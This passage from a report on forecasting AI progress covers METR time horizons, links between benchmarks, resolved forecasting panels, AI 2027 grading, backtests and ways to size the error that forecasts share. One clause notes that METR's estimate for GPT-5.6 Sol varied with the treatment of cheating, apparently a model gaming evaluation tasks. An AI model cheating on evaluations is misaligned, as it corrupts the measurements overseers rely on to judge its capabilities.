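The estimate also depends on a few old models. The rounded figures in the table give a slope of 1.26, but without the two versions of GPT-4 it falls to 1.03. Most of the evidence for a changed scale is therefore that old models' horizons fell and recent models' horizons rose, not that horizons stretched steadily across the range. But GPT-4 is not the only cause of METR's faster trend. The doubling time also fell from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024, although the set of models differs slightly between the two suites.

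Costa calculates that a link with this few systems has an 80% chance of detecting that the slope differs from 1 only if the difference is at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 common systems with the same spread of scores. Missing a 10% difference matters for a long forecast because, at three doublings a year, a 10% error in the growth rate almost doubles or halves the predicted horizon after three years.

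Doubling the spread of the common models' old scores improves precision about as much as using four times as many models. But a wider spread requires old models, and evaluators can lose access to them. METR re-estimated only 14 of its original 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

Costa's second example shows that the result can depend on the scale. He compared the scores of six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores is 0.98 on the logit scale, 1.31 in percentages and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale. An analyst could conclude that the new test preserves the differences between models or nearly doubles them. The logit scale accounts for the limits at 0% and 100%, which is a good reason to prefer it, but the two tests also differ in content.

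#### Where the evidence comes from

Costa first tried to forecast capability from training compute, but only seven of the 62 systems in his audit had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Developers had not disclosed enough to estimate compute for 19 of the 27 closed systems, and none of the 35 systems with publicly available weights had a METR horizon. A curve relating compute to time horizon would depend on seven systems that were not a random sample.

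Costa found that 52 of 71 quantitative results, or 73%, came from METR's time horizon programme. He divides 1 by the sum of the squares of all the sources' shares, which gives an effective number of 1.85 equally represented sources. This measures how concentrated the results are, not how strongly their errors correlate.

Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, and he chose systems partly for the analysis he hoped to run, so these percentages describe his own collection and the 73% is not an estimate for AI evaluation in general. The 73% also depends on how he counted. He had both 50% and 80% horizons for 26 systems, which would account for all 52 METR results, and counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 58%. A more useful finding is that few systems appear in more than one data source, which limits any attempt to link the sources.

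### Groups, covariates and anchors

Forecasters can try to account for some of these differences between benchmarks. One option is to treat benchmarks as exchangeable only within groups. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes five clusters in Epoch's data: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. If there are G groups of equal size and N benchmarks in all, the variance of their average growth rate, leaving out any error that all groups share, is

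τ²/G + σ²/N

Here τ is the standard deviation between groups and σ the standard deviation within them. Suppose both are 0.6 doublings a year, and there are 40 benchmarks in five groups. The average has a standard deviation of 0.28, but a forecaster who ignores the groups would calculate 0.13. Adding benchmarks to the same five groups cannot reduce the standard deviation of the average below 0.27. If real work is like one more group, the standard deviation for its growth rate is 0.66.

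This method assumes that the forecaster has chosen the right groups. Grouping by subject may be a poor choice, since benchmarks on different subjects correlate almost as strongly as those on the same one. Release date or scoring method might matter more. An old coding test that many models have seen and a new private one would then not be exchangeable. The forecaster also must estimate τ from only five groups. Even if the groups' true averages were known, the 95% confidence interval for an estimated τ of 0.6 would run from about 0.36 to 1.7.

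Another option is to include the differences as covariates, which are measured features that may help predict growth. A simple version is

growth = μ + γz + residual

where z is 1 if a program scores the benchmark and 0 if a person does. The forecaster then assumes that the series are exchangeable once z is taken into account. Suppose six program-scored series average three doublings a year, three human-scored ones average two, and growth rates within each set have a standard deviation of 0.8. The estimated difference γ is one doubling a year, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 2.3.

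The data can support only a few covariates. New benchmarks also tend to have longer tasks and involve more reasoning than old ones, so a regression may not identify which of these features affects growth. If real work is harder to judge than any benchmark, applying the regression to it is another extrapolation.

The remaining option is to link old and new tests through anchors, models or benchmarks common to both. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of quality-adjusted prices for AI services, fixes the slope and difficulty of GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and links successive generations of benchmarks through fixed anchors. This prevents new tests with few scores from distorting the whole scale. The method assumes that the anchors stay effectively the same. If recent models have seen the answers to an anchor test, the scale will overstate their capability and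 make the other tests they take seem harder than they are. The study therefore checks its anchors and refits the scale with a different set. That check would miss contamination that affected both sets equally.

Using shared models avoids this problem only if evaluators run the same versions under the same conditions. When METR changed its evaluation software, it ran five models on the original tasks with both the old and new systems. The differences were modest. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon was 289 minutes with the old software and 270 with the new. METR could then attribute most of the change in its estimates to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

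Costa suggests repeatedly testing a fixed panel of models with publicly available weights, which no developer can withdraw. The results would show how switching to a new benchmark suite changes the measured growth rate. The panel would need new members as AI improves, because a link between the old and new suites based on weaker models may not hold for stronger ones. If both suites contain only tasks that a program can score, the error they share would remain.

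## Forecasts of AI progress checked against outcomes

An audit can uncover a likely cause of shared error and sometimes its direction, but rarely its size. Resolved forecasts are the most direct evidence of size, because subtracting the outcome from the forecast gives the error. If forecasts made on the same day for many benchmarks all miss in the same direction, their average miss estimates the error they share. Averaging the polls within each election revealed shared bias in the same way.

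Forecasts from different dates can share different errors, so the date has to enter the calculation. For benchmark b and forecast origin t, write

forecast − outcome = μ + a_t + c_b + ε

Here μ is the average error over all origins and benchmarks. It is negative if forecasters habitually expect too little progress, and a forecaster who knows its value can correct for it. The term a_t is the additional error shared by every forecast made at origin t. If an unexpected training method raises every score over the next year, a_t is negative for forecasts made just before the method appeared. The term c_b is a lasting tendency to miss in one direction on benchmark b. For example, faulty questions might keep its scores lower than forecasters expect. The term ε covers everything else, such as a strong model happening to appear just before the deadline.

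In the earlier notation, the shared error δ of forecasts made at origin t is μ + a_t, and each series' own error r_i is c_b + ε. A single origin reveals only the sum μ + a_t, so it can't distinguish a permanent bias from one unusual year.

Most of the available outcomes are benchmark scores, so they can be used to check how well people predict scores, but not how closely those scores track performance on real work.

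### Panels from 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, arranged a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score on 30 June of each of the next four years on four benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), Something Something v2 (video recognition) and adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognition of deliberately altered images).

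A year later, the best MATH score was 50.3%, compared with a forecast of 12.7%, and the best MMLU score was 67.5%, compared with a forecast of 57.1%. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was slightly faster than predicted on video and slower on altered images.

Part of the overconfidence came from Hypermind's software, which limited how wide some distributions could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, but he didn't think it would have done the same for MATH. Steinhardt also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety to predict MATH scores with a tool that had no such limit. Samotsvety's forecast for 2026 put a score of 50.3% at about the 75th percentile, but AI reached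 that score in 2022.

The size of the MATH error depends heavily on the deadline. The 50.3% score came from Minerva, a model whose results appeared on the day the forecasts resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so a day earlier the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The following year's error was clearer, since the best score by June 2023 was 69.6% and the 2021 panel had predicted 21%.

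In July 2022, after Minerva's release, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts of the MATH and MMLU results for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their distribution.

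The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, generalists with strong track records. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY is a reading comprehension test.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
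|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad (July 2025) | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen. But much faster progress in language models than expected could have produced all of them. In that case, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability the superforecasters gave the least likely outcome. Counting the outcomes as four separate failures would therefore greatly exaggerate the evidence against the panel.

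The Olympiad question also shows how the set of resolved forecasts can become biased. Forecasters predicted the year in which AI would win gold, so the question could resolve by 2025 only if AI had won by then. If progress had been slow, the question would still be open, and nobody would have counted its forecasts as overestimates of progress. Questions about the score on a fixed date don't have this problem.

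The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Their median forecasts for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were $3.50 and $4.50 per kilogram, but the actual price was $7.50. Their low forecasts for AI were therefore not part of a general tendency to underestimate new technology.

An older set of forecasts points less clearly in one direction. In 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. A separate early analysis of Metaculus forecasts found weak evidence that the crowd had expected more AI progress than occurred. Its result was inconclusive, but the misses on MATH and MMLU are probably not typical of all AI forecasts.

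### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the best scores a year later. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The next table compares the median forecasts with the outcomes and adds the four one-year forecasts from 2021. The last column gives the error, which is the forecast minus the outcome after converting both percentages to the logit scale. A negative error means progress was faster than forecast. For example, a forecast of 27% and an outcome of 50% give an error of −1.

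| Origin | Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome | Error (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | −1.94 |
| August 2021 | MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | −0.44 |
| August 2021 | Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | −0.12 |
| August 2021 | Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | +0.18 |
| End of 2024 | Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | −1.03 |
| End of 2024 | OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | −0.57 |
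| End of 2024 | FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | −0.03 |
| End of 2024 | SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% | +0.55 |

The average error is −0.58 for the 2021 panel and −0.27 for the later one. Both panels' median forecasts were too low on average, but the errors within each group vary so much that neither average is clearly different from zero. If Minerva had appeared a day later, the 2021 average would have been +0.07.

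The survey also covered RE-Bench, which is not scored as a percentage. A score of 1 is the level of a human expert. The median forecast was 1.1 and the best score was 1.13, but this close match depends on which models people tested. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13 on five of the seven problems, and Epoch thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher.

Respondents' reasons help explain the largest underestimate, on Cybench, and the one overestimate, on SWE-bench Verified. Some whose Cybench forecasts were too low had not extrapolated the trend and argued only that the tasks were hard. Many also expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking. Respondents expected fast progress on SWE-bench Verified because companies were training for it and because scores often rise quickly once they pass the halfway point on a benchmark.

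Flaws in SWE-bench Verified may have contributed to the overshoot. Those that OpenAI found could cap scores at about 84%, making the forecast of 88% unreachable. Epoch doubts that flaws held scores down to 80%, because it puts the error rate at 5 to 10% and at least one model has solved 87% of the problems. But models may have memorized some of those solutions, since OpenAI found signs of contamination. The overshoot is therefore poor evidence that AI programming ability grew more slowly than people expected.

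The survey's respondents forecast benchmark scores well, but their errors on questions about the wider world were larger than on most benchmarks and went in both directions. They underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with a median forecast of $16 billion against an outcome of $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% probability that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. But they overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, forecasting 2% when the figure was about 0.6%.

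### The pace of AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario with dated predictions about benchmarks, computing power, revenue and AI's contribution to research. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group calculated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario. A value of 1 means on pace, and 0.5 means half as fast.

Overall progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. The largest benchmark shortfall was again on SWE-bench Verified. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year compared with $18 billion.

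The 65% depends on how the forecasters combined their grades, which they first averaged within categories such as compute and revenue. Averaging the grades of all 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and the median grade is 84%. Both figures are higher partly because seven of the predictions concern compute, which was mostly on pace. The grade for METR's 80% time horizon depends on the baseline. The horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the project's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the original graph, which contained an error.

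The scenario was also only roughly a median forecast. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when writing began. A pace below 1 is evidence that this timeline was too fast, but people who at publication expected slower progress made a smaller error or none.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace from 65% to between 70 and 90%. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that the forecasters had dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the late-2025 compute figures. Dropping the SWE-bench miss would raise the average, while dropping compute figures that were on pace would lower it. Some of the increase may therefore come from the different set of predictions rather than faster progress in 2026.

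The August update also cites agreement among the project's three current methods of predicting when AI will automate coding, which rely on time horizons, company revenue and the speed-up that AI gives programmers. Kokotajlo was struck that all three "independently" gave him nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But each method sets the threshold within the same larger model, with the same assumptions about growth in computing power, and Kokotajlo chose the parameters for all three. The forecasters concede that they may have subconsciously chosen values that confirmed their views. The finding that progress has been slower than AI 2027 predicted is better evidence, because the outcomes could have contradicted it.

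### Forecasts made in 2026

Early results for 2026 suggest that some forecasts were again too low. A mid-January prediction of the 50% time horizon for the year already seemed clearly too conservative by early March (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would achieve by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts' median forecast implied a little under 1.2 doublings by the end of the year, and about 1.05 occurred within three weeks of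 the survey opening.

The longest horizon on record cannot fall unless METR revises it, so the experts' median forecast is at most about 10% above the final figure. The forecast could still be far below that figure, which makes an underestimate more likely.

The final figure may be hard to determine, however. Fithian notes that METR added new models to the original chart one by one until Mythos in May 2026. METR's June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol varied enormously with the treatment of cheating, and its later update uses different tasks. If the best model at the end of the year has results only on the new tasks, the panel's error will include any effect of those tasks on the scale.

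### People and fitted curves

A panel's errors may differ from those of a trend extrapolation. Steinhardt ranked several groups on their forecasts for MATH and MMLU. He placed himself and the Metaculus crowd equal first, followed by the Institute's AI experts, its superforecasters and then Hypermind. These groups forecast the same benchmarks within a few months of one another, so much of the difference must come from the forecasters. Part of a panel's shared error therefore comes from its members, such as from what they have read or how they think about AI, and a fitted curve need not contain that part.

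People who expect rapid AI progress do not always forecast it more accurately. In the AI Digest survey, those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Kokotajlo and a colleague did worst on RE-Bench, where they predicted more progress than occurred. The survey's median forecast for RE-Bench was almost exactly right.

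Simple extrapolation compares well with human judgement. Across the 38 questions that had resolved in the Institute's 2022 tournament, individual participants did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but there was no sign that it beat the algorithm either. This is weak evidence about AI benchmarks, because the questions also covered weapons and climate technology, and many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

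Extrapolation fails when the trend changes. Many respondents who underestimated AI companies' revenue had extrapolated annual growth of two to three times. Part of their error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch calculates that tripling the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, would still have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

METR's original trend had a similar error. Extended from o1 to May 2026, it was about 2.2 doublings below METR's estimate for Mythos. But progress on SWE-bench Verified was slower than forecast, as was progress relative to AI 2027, so people and fitted curves have each overestimated progress in some cases and underestimated it in others.

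### Backtests of extrapolation

Few extrapolations have resolved, but researchers can create more test cases by backtesting. They fit a method to the data available up to a past date and compare its predictions with what followed, as Epoch AI did with its expanding windows.

Early methods predicted benchmark scores from different inputs. Owen (2024) predicted them directly from training compute. A 2025 backtest compared six methods and found that a two-step method performed competitively. It first uses a straight line to predict a model's Elo rating from its release date, then an S-shaped curve to convert that rating into a benchmark score. The Elo ratings are based on people's preferences between pairs of chatbots. Another advantage of this method was that the data it needed were public for leading models.

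*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a newer backtest covering thousands of models with publicly available weights. It estimates the score a developer can expect to reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should fall below. They divided the models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and counted how many models in the next period stayed below it.

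On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models that did not exceed the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, more new models than expected exceeded the curve, most clearly in the earliest comparison. The same happened to a lesser extent on instruction following. Averaged over all benchmarks and periods, the error was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

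These errors are large relative to the 2% of new models that should exceed the curve, since an upward error of two percentage points would double that share. The test was also easier than a real forecast of AI progress, because each period after the first lasted only three months and the researchers compared models only within the range of compute that both periods covered. Someone predicting scores in 2028 would have to extend the curve to larger amounts of compute and also predict how much compute developers will use.

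The mathematics result shows how a stable relationship can shift. Zhang and colleagues note that a new training recipe could raise scores at the same level of compute, so that too many later models exceed the curve. If this happened on all six benchmarks at once, it would be a shared error of the a_t kind. Because it happened mainly on mathematics, the error looks more specific to some benchmarks, though three comparisons cannot establish that it will last.

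Backtests tend to underestimate future errors because the analysts already know what happened. If they try six methods and keep the one that worked best, its success is partly luck. They may also choose benchmarks that are still in use today, though a forecaster at the earlier date might have picked others. Analysts can make a backtest fairer by fixing the method and the rule for choosing benchmarks before they look at the later results.

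### Why many benchmarks are one observation

Suppose a forecaster scores predictions for B benchmarks, all from one origin. If the benchmarks' own errors are independent, the variance of the average error around μ is

σ_a² + (σ_c² + σ_ε²)/B

The σ's are the standard deviations of a_t, c_b and ε. Individual errors in the 2021 and 2024 panels have standard deviations of about 0.9 and 0.7 logits, so with four benchmarks each, the averages have standard errors of 0.47 and 0.34. A hundred benchmarks each would reduce these to less than 0.1 and give a precise estimate of μ + a_t for each origin. But each origin would still provide only one value of a_t, and estimating how much a_t varies requires several.

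Forecasts from one panel for different years don't provide independent errors. The 2021 panel made its forecasts for 2022 and 2023 at the same time, and the same underestimate of language models affected both. Forecasts made at around the same time for the same period have a similar problem. The AI Digest survey and AI 2027 both overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores for 2025, but a single cause, such as faulty problems in the benchmark, could explain both errors.

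The panels above therefore supply roughly three separate origins with outcomes: mid-2021, the second half of 2022 and the end of 2024. The study of election polls, by comparison, covered 608 elections. If the a_t are independent and follow a normal distribution, and if enough benchmarks make the other errors negligible, the estimated standard deviation s from n origins satisfies

(n − 1)s²/σ_a² ~ chi-squared with n − 1 degrees of freedom

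With three origins, the 95% confidence interval for σ_a runs from about 0.5 to 6 times the estimate, s. If s is 0.4 logits, the interval is about 0.2 to 2.5 logits. For a predicted score of 50%, one standard deviation of shared error in either direction would give a range of 45 to 55% at the lower end of that interval and 8 to 92% at the upper end.

More origins narrow the interval slowly. With five origins, it runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and with ten, from 0.7 to 1.8. At one new panel a year, ten origins would not be available until the early 2030s. Backtests could supply more origins sooner if their prediction periods do not overlap. Assuming normally distributed errors may also be too optimistic, because events such as the arrival of reasoning models can occasionally cause unusually large errors.

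Three origins are also too few to estimate the permanent bias μ precisely. With s at 0.4, the 95% interval for μ extends about one logit on each side of the average. All three panels were too low overall, but this is weak evidence for raising the next forecast. If μ were zero and each origin were equally likely to miss in either direction, all three would miss in the same direction one time in four.

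## A forecast that states both kinds of uncertainty

A forecaster with only three past origins still has to choose a size for the shared error. The example below chooses one for a forecast made in July 2025, when METR had just compared growth across nine benchmarks. The target is the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks in February 2026. This is a score, so a forecast of real work would need to allow for further error.

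### The inputs

In the table, an input is "measured" if it comes from test results, "borrowed" if it comes from another period or field, and "assumed" if the forecaster chose it. The growth rates come from METR's comparison, except the SWE-bench Verified rate, which comes from Kwa and colleagues.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Starting time horizon (o3, April 2025) | 94 minutes | Measured |
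| Growth on METR's software suite | 3.0 doublings a year (one every 4 months) | Measured |
| Growth on SWE-bench Verified | 5.2 doublings a year (one every 70 days) | Measured, using estimated human times |
| Growth on a mock AIME | 4.0 doublings a year (one every 3 months) | Measured, using estimated human times |
| Growth in computer use | 3.0 doublings a year | Assumed, because METR called the rate "similar" to other domains |
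| Weight of each group of benchmarks | One third | Assumed |
| Average shared error | Zero | Assumed |
| Standard deviation of the shared error | 1.3 doublings a year | Borrowed from an earlier change in METR's trend |

The growth rate for SWE-bench Verified is probably too high. Its annotators underestimated how long the easiest problems would take METR's contractors, according to Kwa and colleagues. This makes the horizons of weaker models too short, so growth looks faster than it was.

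The four growth rates have a mean of 3.8 doublings a year and a standard deviation of 1.1. Two of them measure software engineering, so the forecaster averages them into one group. The resulting three groups (software, mathematics and computer use) grow at 4.1, 4.0 and 3.0 doublings a year, with a mean of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard deviation fell because averaging hid the difference between the two software series, so the smaller spread does not make the forecast more certain.

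The forecaster leaves out self-driving, at 0.6 doublings a year, because the target is software. Including it as a fourth group would lower the mean to 2.9 and raise the standard deviation to 1.6. The choice of groups therefore affects this forecast more than any refinement of the averaging.

The figure for the shared error comes from METR's history. Its time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or 1.7 doublings a year, but about every four months since 2024, or 3.0 doublings a year. A forecaster who had extended the older trend would have been wrong by 1.3 doublings a year. Using that change as the standard deviation of the next error is as fragile as Chandler's use of one historical gap for climate models, because both rely on a single case.

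### The forecast for February 2026

If H is the time horizon in minutes and t is the number of years since o3's release, the central forecast is

log₂ H = log₂ 94 + 3.7t

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about 0.81 years after o3. That allows for 3.0 doublings, an eightfold increase, so the central forecast is 12.5 hours. The variance of the forecast, in doublings squared, is

0.45² + (0.35² + s²)t²

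The first term is the uncertainty in the starting value. METR's 95% interval for o3 was 48 to 165 minutes, or a standard deviation of about 0.45 doublings. The 0.35 is the standard error of the mean growth rate, 0.6/√3, and s is the standard deviation of the shared error.

With s set to zero, the 80% range is 8 to 20 hours, assuming normally distributed errors. With s at 1.3 doublings a year, it is 4 to 36 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, after the March 2026 correction, was 11 hours 59 minutes, which is inside both ranges and very close to the central forecast.

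The close match is partly luck, because two errors in the July 2025 forecast almost cancelled. Its starting value was low by the standard of METR's later task suite, and its growth rate was too high. METR changed the suite in January 2026 and remeasured o3 at 121 minutes, so a fair comparison with Opus 4.6 should start from that figure. The ensemble's growth rate then gives 16 hours, which is too high.

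Starting from the same 121 minutes, doubling every four months gives about 10.8 hours, and doubling every seven months gives about 5.3 hours. METR's recent software trend was therefore more accurate than either its long-run trend or the three-group average. But the fitting method had also changed. The March correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, so the uncorrected estimate for Opus 4.6 could have been as high as 15 hours.

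One outcome cannot validate an 80% range, because even a 50% range would contain a single outcome half the time. Whether the narrow range succeeded also depends on how METR analyses its data. Two of its alternative estimates for Opus 4.6, 7.2 hours on private tasks only and 7.6 hours after correcting for noise in the task lengths, fall just below the narrow range but well inside the wide one. The task suite also could not have reliably measured a result near the top of either range, because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable.

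### Two years further ahead

Extending the same forecast to February 2028 gives a central estimate of about 2,100 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. The 80% range is 800 to 5,500 hours without the shared error. With it, the range is 72 to 62,000 hours, and the upper end is about 30 years of full-time work.

The uncertainty in the starting value stays at 0.45 doublings, while the effect of an error in the growth rate increases in proportion to time. In February 2026, the shared error accounts for 80% of the variance, the starting value for 15% and the series' own errors for 6%. By February 2028, the shared error accounts for 92% and the starting value for only about 1%. More benchmarks or a more precise measurement of o3 would therefore hardly narrow the 2028 forecast.

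Uncertainty about when AI will reach a one-month time horizon (167 working hours) also comes mostly from the shared error. The central forecast is February 2027. If growth is slower by one standard error of the ensemble mean, the date is about two months later. If growth is slower by one standard deviation of the shared error, the date is a year later, in February 2028. If growth is faster by that same amount, the date is less than six months earlier, in August 2026. The delay is larger because the time needed is the number of doublings divided by the growth rate, so each equal reduction in the rate adds more time than the last.

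Kwa and colleagues' forecast depends on which trend they extend. Their long-run trend gives a central date of mid-2029 for a one-month horizon, but if progress follows the 2024–2025 trend instead, about half the probability falls in 2027 or earlier. They have little confidence in the faster trend because it rests on only seven frontier models.

### Setting the size of the shared error

Past forecast errors are the best basis for estimating uncertainty when enough of them exist. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, backtested trend forecasts for the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to polyester fibre. They estimated each trend from the previous five yearly changes and made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

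In their simplest model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. For a forecast τ years ahead based on m past changes, the mean squared error is roughly proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the trend exactly. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, which adds the same amount to the forecast error every year. Farmer and Lafond found that real errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the mean squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They could match the size by letting part of each shock carry over into the following year. The AI example above has no term for new shocks, so its ranges may be too narrow.

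Faster-improving technologies were also harder to predict. The standard deviation of a year's change was roughly three-quarters of the average yearly improvement. If the same ratio held for AI time horizons, growth of 3.7 doublings a year would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 doublings, more than twice the shared error assumed above. But the relationship may not hold for AI, because the fastest technology in the data, DNA sequencing, improved by only 1.2 doublings a year. The relationship also describes costs, which may behave differently from test scores.

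These figures cover a forecast's total error, including any part specific to one method. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) suggests that much of the error is shared by different methods. It compares Moore's law, which predicts costs from the passage of time, with Wright's law, which predicts them from cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two missed in the same direction and by a similar amount, so their agreement would have been weak evidence that either was accurate.

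Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved with longer histories, up to 16 years, the longest they tested in detail. In July 2025 that finding would have favoured METR's seven-month trend, but the four-month trend did better. One case doesn't overturn the finding, though it is a reason for caution in applying it to a field whose trend has recently changed.

#### Expert judgement

When few past forecast errors are on record, a forecaster can ask experts. In structured expert judgement, an analyst asks each expert separately for a range of values and tests the experts on questions with known answers. The analyst can then give more weight to experts whose ranges contain the right answers about as often as they should.

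To set s, the analyst could ask experts how far average growth on benchmarks might differ from growth in the target over the next two years. If their combined 90% range runs from two doublings a year too slow to two too fast, and they expect a normal distribution, s is about 1.2 doublings a year. The analyst should ask about the ensemble's error, because experts who only forecast the time horizon may disagree little and still all be wrong.

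Farmer and Lafond warn that shared information, herding and vested interests can bias expert opinion. Forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Test questions would help identify overconfident experts, but doing well on questions about benchmark scores is only weak evidence that an expert can judge AI's performance on real work.

#### Rules and ranges

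A single widening factor cannot suit both short and long forecasts, even though a fixed rule sounds more objective. In the worked example, the shared error makes the range 2.2 times as wide for February 2026 and 3.5 times as wide for February 2028, measured in doublings. *The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026), a self-published book, describes a rule adapted from finance that widens an interval to allow for the many models a forecaster may have tried. Saks predicted that the rule would widen one well-known AI forecast by a factor of at least 2.3, but the calculation gave 1.285. The rule also addresses only overfitting, which is one of several possible sources of shared error.

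If no value of s is easy to defend, the forecaster can report results for several. The table keeps every other input the same.

| Standard deviation of shared error (doublings a year) | 80% range for February 2026 | 80% range for the date of a one-month horizon | Chance of a one-month horizon by February 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 20 hours | November 2026 to May 2027 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 6 to 25 hours | September 2026 to October 2027 | 95% |
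| 1.3 | 4 to 36 hours | July 2026 to September 2028 | 83% |
| 2.0 | 3 to 57 hours | May 2026 to June 2031 | 74% |

The late end of the date range is most sensitive to s. Increasing s from 1.3 to 2.0 moves the early end by two months and the late end by almost three years. Readers who mainly need to know how soon AI could reach the threshold can therefore get a fairly stable answer without agreeing on s.

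### Averages, stacking and scenarios

The forecaster also has to decide how to combine different models of growth. A plain average needs no record of past performance, and no single bad forecast can dominate it. But it can produce a value that none of the models predicts. Starting from 121 minutes, the two models predict 10.8 and 5.3 hours for February 2026, while averaging their four-month and seven-month growth rates gives 7.6 hours. Averaging the models' probability distributions instead preserves both possibilities.

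Weighting models by past performance is attractive if they differ in quality. Bayesian model averaging weights each model by the probability that it is the true one, given the data. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) warns that when none of the models is true, this method can put nearly all the weight on a single wrong model.

Stacking chooses the weights that would have predicted best. As described in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017), the analyst uses leave-one-out tests to find the probability p_k(i) that model k gives to each missing observation i. The weights w_k then maximise

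Σ_i log(Σ_k w_k p_k(i))

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) calls the resulting mixture a linear pool.

Suppose model A assigns a probability of 0.8 to the actual outcome in 11 of 20 cases and 0.2 in the other nine, while model B does the reverse. If the two models start with equal weights, Bayesian model averaging gives A 94% of the weight. With 200 cases in the same proportions, A gets practically all of it. Stacking gives A 58% whether there are 20 cases or 200, because B does well in the cases where A does badly.

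Stacking avoids Williamson and Goldstein's objection that model averaging presupposes a true model. Like any weighting scheme, though, it cannot correct an error that all the models share. The weights for a two-year forecast should come from earlier two-year forecasts, not from leave-one-out tests. With only one outcome, such as the estimate for Opus 4.6, stacking gives all the weight to whichever model did best, so equal weights are easier to defend until there are many more outcomes.

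A forecaster can also publish several scenarios without weights. The next table starts from o3's 94-minute horizon and shows when each scenario reaches one month.

| Scenario | One-month horizon |
|---|---|
| Time horizons double every 3 months | December 2026 |
| They double every 4 months | July 2027 |
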